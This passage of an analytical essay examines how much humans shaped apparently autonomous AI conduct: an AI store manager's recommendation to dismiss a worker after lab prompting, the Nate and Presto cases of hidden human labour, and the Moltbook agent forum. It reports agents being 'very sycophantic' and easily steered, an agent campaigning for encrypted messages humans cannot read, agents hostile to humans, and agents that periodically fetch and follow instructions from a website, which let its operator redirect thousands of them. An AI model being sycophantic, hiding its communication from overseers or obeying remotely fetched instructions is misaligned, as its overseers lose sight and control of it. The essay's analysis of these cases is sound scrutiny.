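Luna then stopped applying the rule. According to the lab's blog post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook "disappeared" from its memory. The lab had set up that memory, so its design choices may have contributed to the delay. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recorded only six of the late arrivals. Once, when working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports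 that the worker bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission. On another occasion, Luna wrote "STOP" when the worker was about to leave the shop unattended.

Luna would probably not have dismissed the worker at that point without the lab's involvement. TechFeed cites an earlier study by the lab in which Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier".

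LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter that draws on TIME's report, dates the lab's intervention to July. The lab's staff told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".

Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning. A researcher replied that the worker had already had several formal talks, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole record only after this reply. It then recommended dismissal, citing lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability, and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

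The accounts disagree about whether the worker had been warned, which matters because the handbook made a warning the first step. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training. The consultant Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says that Luna let all 17 late shifts pass without a warning. The lab's earlier study may have covered a period before the warnings began. If the worker had not been warned, the researcher's correction was false and removed the milder option for no good reason.

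People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal over the improvement plan. According to Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person held one.

### Whether the lab suggested the answer

Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" invites the answer no. The researcher sent the second message after Luna had proposed something milder, and an agent trained to be helpful may treat an objection to its first answer as a request for a different one. LobsterBlog says that Luna recommended dismissal only after a manager at the lab had made clear that this was the desired outcome. That claim is a second-hand reading of TIME's report and is stronger than the other accounts support. But the lab knew that its agents were easy to steer. In its 2025 report, it called them all "very sycophantic" and recommended reminding them of their profit goal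 to counter customers' demands. Those agents ran on older models, so Luna may have been harder to steer.

There is also a good case that the judgement was partly Luna's. The researcher's correction, if true, gave Luna a fact that any manager would need, and Luna's own policy allowed dismissal after repeated lateness. Luna also compiled the grounds for dismissal, several of which were unrelated to attendance.

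Andon Labs replayed the scenario on seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and one, GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. The lab concluded that more capable models choose dismissal more consistently. In a later test, the much older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. If the replays included the lab's messages, those messages did not lead every model to recommend dismissal, since GPT-5.6 Terra never did.

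However, three runs per model is a small sample. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about 34% of the time (0.7³). The lab also varied the model, but the dispute is about the messages. To test the messages, a replay would keep Luna's model, memory and records fixed and compare at least three versions: no message, a neutral request to check attendance against the handbook, and the messages the lab sent. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of prompting a review at all, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the wording and the correction. An outsider would first have to establish which model to run, because The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6.

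The search for a replacement comes closer to such a test. According to TechFeed, Luna recommended a candidate with several warning signs, and in replays the models did the same in all 21 runs. After one message from the lab reminding them of the dismissed worker's conduct, the models decided in 18 of the 21 runs to check references before hiring. The message contained relevant information, so the models may not have been merely complying, but the result suggests how much a reminder from the lab could affect a decision about staff.

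Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees. It gave the candidate a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. The lab insisted on at least one reference, none came, and the candidate did not get the job. The lab's staff were evidently willing to overrule Luna, so their approval of the dismissal is better evidence of a human decision than it would be if automation bias had made their reviews a formality.

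Luna wrote the rule and assembled the reasons. The lab prompted the review, objected to the milder proposal and made the final decision, so it contributed at least as much to the dismissal as Luna did.

### The announcement, the headlines and the OECD's entries

The lab wrote on X that, for the first time it knew of, "an AI boss has fired a human employee". It also wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision, and its blog post called the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". "Remind" and "nudge" fit the request to look up the handbook, but they are too mild for a question about the worker's fit followed by an objection to a warning. Still, Goryachev credits the lab with publishing the details that make this criticism possible, noting that few companies volunteer an experiment in which their own system underperformed.

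Many headlines said that an AI had fired a worker, without mentioning the lab's part. *AI boss fires first human worker in San Francisco* (Mullick, 2026) also left the lab's part out of its summary. The headline of Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* said that the agent "decided to fire one". *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) credited the AI in its headline, but its summary stated that humans had reviewed and carried out the decision. *首个被AI老板开除的人类员工是谁*, by the Chinese account 艺态研判 (2026) on the portal Sina, overstated the AI's role most clearly. It called this the first known dismissal that a language model had made "independently" as a manager.

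Other writers used the same facts and divided responsibility correctly between Luna and the humans. The Next Web put "Luna did not decide this on its own" in a subheading, and Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, wrote that humans had shaped and carried out the decision. Barmann thought Luna seemed to have been "led to this decision by the humans", though the article's headline attributed the decision to Luna. Readers who saw only the headlines would have learned less about the lab's role than the lab disclosed in its own announcement.

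The error also appeared in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor's entries are AI-generated, and the OECD says they do not represent its official views. Its earlier entry on the shop, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, drew on news reports from April and stated that Luna "autonomously runs store operations", which matched the lab's own publicity for the launch.

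By August the lab had disclosed its part in the dismissal, but the OECD still stated in the summary of *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) that the AI "fired a human employee". It mentions human involvement in the final decision only further down, where it explains that it classified the event as an incident because of the shop's financial losses, not the worker's lost job. Anyone who counts cases by their summaries will record an AI dismissing a person with no human involved in the decision.

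### Who would answer for an unfair dismissal

If the worker sued, the obvious defendant would be Andon Labs. It was the legal employer, its staff approved the dismissal, and one of them delivered the news. Luna has no legal personality, so it can't be sued. Goryachev says that employers in general remain responsible "whatever produced the recommendation". An autonomy defence, the argument that the AI did it by itself, would be weak here. Petersson said that the lab would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision and did not think this was one, so by his account the lab considered the dismissal and let it stand.

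As the formal employer, the lab would have to answer a legal claim over the dismissal, but the worker would not necessarily win. California presumes that employment is at will, so an employer can usually dismiss someone without good cause, though not for a discriminatory or retaliatory reason. A court hearing a claim of discrimination or retaliation would examine the real reason for the dismissal, using evidence such as Luna's records, the lab's messages and any notes the reviewers made. Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, so the records are incomplete. If other workers had been late and kept their jobs, the lab would have to explain the difference in treatment, even if Luna alone had excused them.

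The lab is responsible even for decisions that its staff may never have seen. Luna approved one employee's request to work every day in May to save for a car, a schedule that TechFeed says may have breached California labour law. For the dismissal, the lab can identify the people who asked the question and gave the approval. If nobody at the lab checked the May schedule, then Luna alone approved it, but the lab would still be liable as the employer.

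## Nate and Presto: human workers presented as automation

Andon Labs disclosed that its staff had prompted Luna's recommendation, though many headlines left them out. In two US cases, companies hid people who did far more of the work. Nate, a New York start-up, told investors that its shopping app completed purchases by itself, but contractors, mostly in the Philippines, allegedly typed in the orders. Presto Automation, a Californian company, told investors that its drive-through ordering system eliminated human order taking, but workers abroad entered the orders. Although the companies made most of these claims before language-model agents were on sale, they were promising the same kind of independence.

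### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper who found a pair of trainers on a retailer's site could press one button in the app, and Nate's AI would supposedly pick the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that it had charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil suit. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he raised over $42 million from investors.

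Saniger's first pitch document called Nate "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere". In February 2020, an investor's employee asked him for the current failure rate, meaning "when a human needs to get involved". He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, an employee who worked on automation told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

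He could argue that his written answer was a projection, because in it he excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock goods and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". But the investor's employee had asked about the failure rate "today".

The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Nate used hundreds of contractors, called "purchasing assistants", at a call centre in the Philippines. It says Saniger ordered employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and called the data a trade secret. The SEC alleges that he also forbade the automation engineers to discuss their progress with other staff, so most of Nate's employees did not know how little the AI could do.

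Investors could try the app, but Nate controlled what they saw. Engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. They also had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Investors therefore couldn't tell from a successful purchase whether software had made it.

In October 2021 a tropical storm struck the Philippines and Nate fell behind. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded* reports, citing the indictment, that the company opened a second call centre in Romania and that Saniger had investors' orders handled first. If that is right, the backlog is good evidence that call centre workers were doing the work, since the storm would not have slowed an app that ran without them.

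That autumn Nate also began using bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been trained on. The bots completed a significant share of orders and raised Nate's automation rate, but they were not the technology Saniger had presented to investors. His pitch document had dismissed bots because they crash when a shop changes its site.

In June 2022 an article in The Information, a technology news site, questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023. Its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

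Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and his $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel said both cases were in their early stages. The firm's *The First Real Test* (2026) lists a September deadline for pretrial motions in the criminal case and a status conference on 5 November, which made a verdict before 2027 unlikely. The SEC's suit had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain.

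### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

The SEC made official findings against Presto in a January settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its product, Presto Voice, took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants, at first with technology from another company, Hi Auto, and later also with Presto's own.

| Technology | Orders that needed an off-site worker | What Presto told investors |
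|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's, from November 2021 | Some, but Presto did not know how many | The technology was Presto's, and it completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically |
| Presto's first version, from September 2022 | All | It eliminated human order taking, and its "non-intervention" rate was above 95% |
| Presto's newer version, on trial from June 2023 | About 70% | Nothing about off-site workers until October 2023, and no figure until November |

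In Presto's first version, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and software then gave the customer a spoken confirmation. The system could not process an order without the worker. If a customer got the wrong burger, the software might have transcribed the order wrong or the worker might have mistyped it, but the customer had no way of knowing that a worker was involved.

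Presto's 95% "non-intervention" rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Suppose a restaurant takes 100 orders, an off-site worker enters all of them, and a cashier corrects five. The non-intervention rate is 95%, and the share of orders completed without any human help is 0%. The first figure helps a restaurant manager decide how many people to put on a shift. But Presto also called it the "automated order completion" rate, which an investor would naturally have read as the share completed without any human help.

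Many people inside Presto knew about the workers. In October 2022 a senior executive advised colleagues not to quote an automation rate to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking that its SEC filings were accurate.

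Presto corrected its claims in three filings, only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it said that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants trying the newer version, and that at most restaurants with Presto's own technology, every order needed them. It also put the average non-intervention rate for that technology at 85%, which suggests that the earlier claim of over 95% may have been too high even by Presto's own definition.

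The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. It imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, after considering the company's finances, cooperation and corrected disclosures. By contrast, two investment advisers that settled SEC charges over false AI claims in 2024 paid $225,000 and $175,000, according to Quinn Emanuel. Little of Presto was left by the time of the order. A week earlier, Presto (2025) had announced the sale of its assets to a group of investors, who planned to carry on the business as Presto Phoenix.

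### Why the statements were unlawful

A company may lawfully use people to complete orders, but the SEC objected to what Nate and Presto told investors. The securities laws it applied prohibit a seller of shares from making an untrue statement of material fact or leaving out a fact that investors need to avoid being misled by what the seller does say. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

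Automation mattered to investors because if a worker has to complete every order, the wage bill rises with sales. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) reports that Nate presented the lack of human involvement as its route to growth. In Presto's case, the SEC cited a stock analyst who had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human was involved, and who would have considered the actual human involvement material when rating the shares.

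The two cases differ in the state of mind that the authorities must prove. The provision used against Presto, section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, requires only negligence, so a company can violate it by being careless about what its automation figures mean. Against Saniger, the SEC also alleges knowing or reckless fraud, so the Slack message and the restricted dashboard matter as evidence of what he knew.

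The SEC can compare the overall share of human work with the company's statement denying it, so a court doesn't have to decide who produced any particular order. This is much simpler than working out how much Luna and Andon Labs each contributed to a dismissal.

Quinn Emanuel, which defends companies against the SEC, sees these cases as applying an old legal theory to a new industry. It compares them with the SEC's 2018 case against Theranos, which claimed to run many blood tests on its own analyser but processed most samples on modified commercial machines. It adds that companies have usually settled AI cases without admitting anything, so the limits of the theory remain unclear. Saniger's would be the first of these AI cases to go to trial.

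Other courts have accepted similar arguments. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that a federal jury in California convicted the founder of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency start-up, of deceiving investors by saying that its automatic trading platform was running. The platform was not running, and the case involved no hidden workers. In Delaware, the head of the Court of Chancery, a leading US business court, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case over AI claims. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) interprets the decision as a warning that the court will not always excuse such claims as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to count as a lie. A company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by claiming that its AI works when it does not.

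### What shoppers and diners could claim

Nate and Presto misled other people as well as investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Saniger told both the public and investors that the app bought things autonomously, and that contractors imitated the automation that users believed was real. But the charges are for defrauding investors. The SEC wants Saniger to give up his gains, pay penalties and stay out of senior company posts, none of which would change the position of shoppers.

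Shoppers also had reason to care, because they had trusted an app with their billing and shipping details. The contractors who completed the checkout by hand presumably had to see at least some of them. A shopper might accept software handling a home address but object to a stranger in a call centre reading it. Presto's diners had less at stake, since the workers mainly needed the text of an order. The restaurants that bought the system had more reason to complain, because some Presto executives feared that terms such as "automation rate" would mislead these customers too.

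Consumer protection law covers this harm better. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. An enforcer would have to show that the claim of automation reached shoppers and mattered to them. That would be easier to argue for someone who entrusted Nate with payment details than for someone who ordered a burger through Presto and received it. Notices telling customers they are dealing with AI would not have helped, because Nate and Presto concealed the human workers.

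### When human help is ordinary practice

The best defence of hidden staff is that new automated systems usually need human help. Staff complete customers' orders while engineers improve the software, and those orders can serve as training examples. If the law penalised human help, companies would have a reason to release systems before they worked safely on their own.

Saniger made a version of this argument after the 2022 article. According to Quinn Emanuel, he said Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risk, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". Prosecutors accept that he acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. In the indictment, as quoted by The National, they also concede that automation was "always the goal". Presto did make progress, since its newer version completed about 30% of orders without an off-site worker and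 the first version had completed none.

Human workers are a "fallback" only if the software tries first and they step in when it fails. In Nate's early years, the app sent its orders straight to contractors, and Presto's first version could not finish an order without human help. Both companies also described a goal as if they had already reached it. Investors can decide for themselves whether to fund software that may work in two years, but they need to know that it does not work yet.

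Both companies could have been ordinary businesses if they had disclosed the work people did. Presto could have told investors from the start that software transcribed the orders, that off-site workers entered all of them, and that it hoped to need fewer workers later. It might have raised less money, but the same workers could have done the same job lawfully. Presto's three corrections show how much detail such a disclosure needs. Presto gave no number in its October filing, and in November it gave one without saying which restaurants the number covered. Investors needed to know what share of orders people handled, which people Presto was counting, and which version of the product the figure described.

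The case against Saniger rests on the allegation that he gave a false automation rate. He could have declined to give one. Secrecy alone proves little, because many honest companies keep their performance data confidential.

### Hidden labour and hidden edits

Workers at Nate and Presto did tasks that were presented as automated. The xAI employees who edited Grok's instructions and the staff in the invented shop only changed how the system behaved, while the system itself wrote the replies or handled refunds. Outsiders overstate the system's autonomy in both situations, but hidden labour is much easier to prove.

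Hidden labour has to continue for as long as the product runs, so it leaves contracts, wage payments, order logs and hundreds of witnesses. An investigator can count the orders that people completed. It is also simple to test whether the workers are doing the work, because it stops or slows when they do, as it allegedly did after the storm. An edit to an agent may leave no usable record. If someone removes the edit, the agent keeps working but decides some cases differently, so proving the edit's effect takes a replay test.

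Hidden labour also contradicts the company's claims more directly than configuration does. "No human involvement" is false if a contractor types in the order. But if the invented shop advertised that its agent handled refund requests without human involvement, the claim would still be literally true after staff added the line about asking twice, because no employee looked at any request. Yet that line accounted for most of the refusals.

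The rule against misleading omissions might still apply. The SEC found Presto's references to "our technology" misleading because the company had not adequately disclosed its reliance on Hi Auto. By the same reasoning, a company that told investors its agent judged every claim on the merits could mislead them by not disclosing an instruction to refuse most first requests. The SEC would have to show that the instruction changed the results enough to matter to investors.

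## Moltbook: telling human-prompted posts from agents' own

Human involvement was harder to measure on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, than at Nate, where an investigator could count the orders that contractors typed. Moltbook invited agents to post and people to watch. Within days the agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete, and many observers thought they were doing so on their own initiative. But a person could have typed any of those posts, told an agent what to write, or given it a character days earlier that made the subject likely. The agent could also have picked the subject itself. In each case, the post would have appeared under the agent's name.

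### How an agent came to post

Most accounts ran on OpenClaw, the software also behind MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a programmer. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how owners enrolled their agents. The owner sent the agent a link to a file of instructions, the agent installed them and registered, and the owner posted on X to confirm ownership. The instructions also told the agent to add a recurring task to a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent was to fetch a page from Moltbook's website "and follow it" if four or more hours had passed since its last check.

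The heartbeat is OpenClaw's timer. It wakes the agent when nobody has sent a message and prompts the model to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow its instructions. If nothing needs doing, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. In OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026, the timer ran every 30 minutes by default, so Moltbook's four-hour interval was a condition for the agent to check each time it woke. Owners could restrict heartbeats to certain hours of the day or trigger one by hand.

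The agent's character came from its persona file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to have opinions and calls the file "yours to evolve", though it asks it to tell the user about any change. The computer scientist Cohney (2026) notes in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* that an owner who would enjoy watching an agent start a religion can write the details into SOUL.md beforehand.

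Moltbook's operators influenced the posts too. Their instruction file gave agents suggestions for posts, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Agents kept fetching new instructions from the website, so whoever controlled it could redirect thousands of agents without their owners doing anything.

### The exposed database

The security firm Wiz found that some of the activity on Moltbook, which Elon Musk had called "the very early stages of the singularity", could be explained by people running many agents or posing as them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a database that anyone could read and alter using a key visible in the site's code. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database linked them to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how fast people could register agents, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

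The database also held every agent's login token, which would have let a stranger post as that agent. Wiz's staff edited an existing post to prove that they could. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw separately, and 404 Media reported it. Moltbook fixed the last of the flaws by 01:00 UTC on 1 February, but anyone who had found the key could have written or edited a post from before then.

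Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership figures alone don't establish that, because someone with 88 agents might have scripted every post, or might have registered the agents and then forgotten them. Most of the claimed agents were probably inactive, since Li (2026) counted only 55,932 authors in the site's first two weeks in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

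Some of the posts that caused alarm had clear links to humans. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. An agent called Eudaemon_0 unsettled readers by campaigning for encrypted messages that humans could not read. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* that the agent's owner had created the messaging app it favoured.

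### Reading the gaps between posts

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to separate prompted from unprompted posts across the whole site. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and that human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the mean interval (σ/μ).

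Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours between posts. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. Its mean is similar, at 5.0 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.5, so its coefficient is about 1.1.

Li classified authors below 0.5 as autonomous, above 1.0 as human-influenced, and in between as ambiguous. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1.0. The remaining 82% of all authors had posted too rarely to classify.

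These figures come from the current version of the paper, dated 12 February 2026. The first version, dated 7 February, gives different figures. A copy on Li's university website has "v2" in its file name but contains the 7 February text, so a reader can easily cite the wrong version.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
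| Minimum posts to classify an author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Link between timing and content or ownership | Weak but significant | Almost none |
| Threads that drew more comments | Those begun by regular authors | Those begun by irregular authors |

Li writes that the changes from the longer dataset "refine but do not alter the core findings", but this understates them. Some of the rise in the human-influenced share probably comes from the new minimum, because the coefficient tends to be low when an author has only two or three gaps. More importantly, timing is no longer linked with content and ownership, and the first version had used that link as confirmation that timing measured human involvement.

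### Whether timing detects prompting

In the first version, irregular authors were more likely to have owners with no followers on X, which suggests disposable accounts, and their posts contained more advertising and other signs of human direction. In the current version, timing has an association of only 0.04 with content and with ownership, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). Li interprets this to mean that the signals reflect different aspects of an agent's behaviour, since an agent can advertise unprompted or write philosophy on request. If so, Li cannot use the other signals to confirm what timing measures. Li also had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the method.

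The main remaining support is a natural experiment. After the breach, Moltbook was offline for 44 hours by Li's count, and it reset every agent's login token before reopening on 3 February. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts.

But a person had to log every agent back in, including any that chose their own topics. The agents that came back first had attentive owners, and those owners didn't necessarily dictate the posts.

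The outage could also have created the irregularity. Li mentions discarding only gaps shorter than one second, so the outage presumably counts as a gap for any agent that posted both before and after it. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours and has ten such gaps, plus one of 44 hours spanning the outage. Its mean gap is 7.6 hours and the standard deviation is 11.5, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.5, so Li's method would class the agent as human-influenced despite its fixed schedule. Agents that returned within hours of the restart and had posted often enough to classify were probably on the site before it closed.

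The paper also contradicts itself about who returned first. Elsewhere Li reports that 47.9% of authors active from 3 to 6 February were regular, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and says agents on timers resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The 87.7% and 36.9% figures are left over from the first version. The length of the outage is doubtful too. Li's timestamps, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart, but Li also records 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

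### Tracing six themes

For each of six popular themes, Li searched for the earliest post containing the theme's keywords, classified the post's author by timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in prevalence after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
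| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this could easily be due to chance. Only four of the first authors could be classified, and only about 15% of classifiable authors were regular. Four classifiable authors picked at random would include no regular one about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

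The keywords are also broad. "Existence" counts towards consciousness and "humans are" towards hostility, so a post saying that humans are kind would count as anti-human. The first author to use a word also does not necessarily inspire the later ones. Li argues that the earliest consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, was too sophisticated for "an untrained system". But language models are trained, and they write such posts easily. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* observes that Claude models drift towards the nature of consciousness whenever they talk to one another for long. Moltbook's instructions also suggested the related subject of "agent life".

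Li's argument from prevalence has a similar weakness. References to "my human" fell almost fourfold after the restart, more than the consciousness posts did, yet Li attributes that fall to an interruption in the platform's suggestions rather than to absent human prompters. Other themes could have declined for the same reason. Li's verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on the decline in hostile posts, since the timing of the theme's first author was ambiguous. For some of these posts, there is better evidence of human involvement. Li found 118 identical posts reading "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from very irregular authors, and these posts look like ordinary spam for upvotes.

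The religion is harder to explain. Its founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", which Li considers typical of human comic writing. The founding agent's owner told others that it all happened "while I slept". Alexander doubts this and suspects human guidance or a standing prompt to keep working on the religion. The owner could also have written the idea into the agent's files the day before and then slept while the agent acted on it.

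### What a timer cannot reveal

An unprompted agent can easily look irregular, because the heartbeat schedules checks and the agent decides at each check whether to post. According to Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary of the site's instructions, the agent should consider posting only if about 24 hours have passed since its last post. If an agent posts at each check with probability *p*, independently of its earlier decisions, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a quarter of its checks scores about 0.87, which Li calls ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

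Limiting the hours when an agent can run can raise the coefficient much higher. A copy of the instructions in ClawHub's *Molt Skills* sets a 30-minute interval between checks. Suppose an agent posts at every check, but its owner allows heartbeats only from 9 am to 10 pm, as in an example in OpenClaw's documentation. Each day then has 25 gaps of half an hour and one of 11.5 hours. This gives a coefficient of about 2.3, which is in Li's "very irregular" category, even though nobody prompted the agent.

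A person can also post at regular intervals. Li argues that a steady rhythm is hard to fake, but concedes that operators could schedule their prompts with a single line of configuration. Elsewhere, Li treats mechanical timing as evidence of human control. Four accounts produced 32% of the comments in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li infers that a single operator ran all four with a script. The timing is strong evidence that someone coordinated the accounts, though Li also considers several operators possible because the comments varied.

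The most serious limit of timing is that it can only detect prompting while it happens. If an owner writes "found a religion" in SOUL.md and then leaves the agent alone, the agent posts on its own schedule about a subject the owner chose. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, describes the agents as closer to programmable personas than independent actors because human-written files specify their beliefs and topics, though it acknowledges that some owners leave their agents a good deal of latitude.

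*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) shows how hard it is to classify a post as human-prompted or the agent's own. The researchers deployed agents on Moltbook with different combinations of personality, model and rules. One set of rules, called Maverick, gives the agent "FULL autonomy" and tells it to take initiative and not wait for human input. An agent that follows these rules chooses what to post, but it does so under a person's instructions to act on its own initiative.

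### Other ways of finding the author

Researchers who examined the text of posts ran into different problems. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* scored the 1,000 most popular posts on whether a person or an agent seemed to have written them, basing 70% of the score on a language model's judgement and 30% on statistics such as variation in sentence length. It concluded that people had probably written two-thirds of the posts, including 54 of the 93 it flagged as seeking power. Posts it attributed to agents were still 1.43 times as likely to be flagged as those it attributed to people. Propensity Labs acknowledges that people could have pasted in text from an AI or instructed their agents to seek power.

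*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit, the human forum it imitates. A classifier identified authors from writing style alone 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, against 45.8% on Reddit. Individual authors also varied the length of their posts 36% less on Moltbook, which the researchers consider consistent with fixed system prompts. These results are good evidence that many accounts had stable configurations, but they don't show who wrote those configurations. A person who used an AI model to write posts and submitted them by hand might also have a similarly stable style.

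Other studies have left the question open. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but it did not check that every account was non-human and limited its conclusions accordingly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes identities on the site as ambiguous because verification was so weak. Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), and studies have continued to appear since.

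Timing and text therefore answer different questions, and even together they leave the most important distinction unresolved.

| How the post came about | Likely timing | Likely style of text | Who chose the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types it and posts it as an agent | Irregular | Human | The person |
| A person tells the agent to post about consciousness now | Irregular | AI | The person |
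| The owner writes a religion into SOUL.md and leaves | Depends on the schedule | AI | Mostly the owner |
| The owner's prompt is "go viral" and the agent invents a religion | Depends on the schedule | AI | The agent, towards the owner's goal |
| The agent picks a subject with no such prompt | Depends on the schedule | AI | The agent |

The last three look the same from outside, so an investigator needs the agent's files and messages to tell them apart. The investigator could then replay the same Moltbook feed to the same model with and without the owner's line about religion. If the agent founded religions just as often without the line, the line would not explain the posts.

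OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the program has since replaced the heartbeat with separate scheduled jobs, each of which keeps its own prompt and run history. An owner could use these records to show that a post came from a scheduled run, but outsiders would still have to rely on the owner to release them.

### Role-play and responsibility

Alexander thinks it matters less than it seems whether the agents on Moltbook are role-playing. Some people dismissed Moltbook on those grounds, since a model that plays a prophet is only producing the text a prophet might write. Alexander imagines someone playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair who asks at each moment what a real barbarian would do. Once the performer has recruited a horde, looted a bank and overthrown the mayor, it hardly matters whether he is pretending.

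Alexander would instead ask whether the agents' posts have real causes and effects. If they do, an agent that complains about a cryptocurrency project should be more likely to avoid such projects later, and an agent whose religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath should stop using them that day. By this standard he judged Moltbook "not too real yet", because agents founded many things and abandoned nearly all of them.

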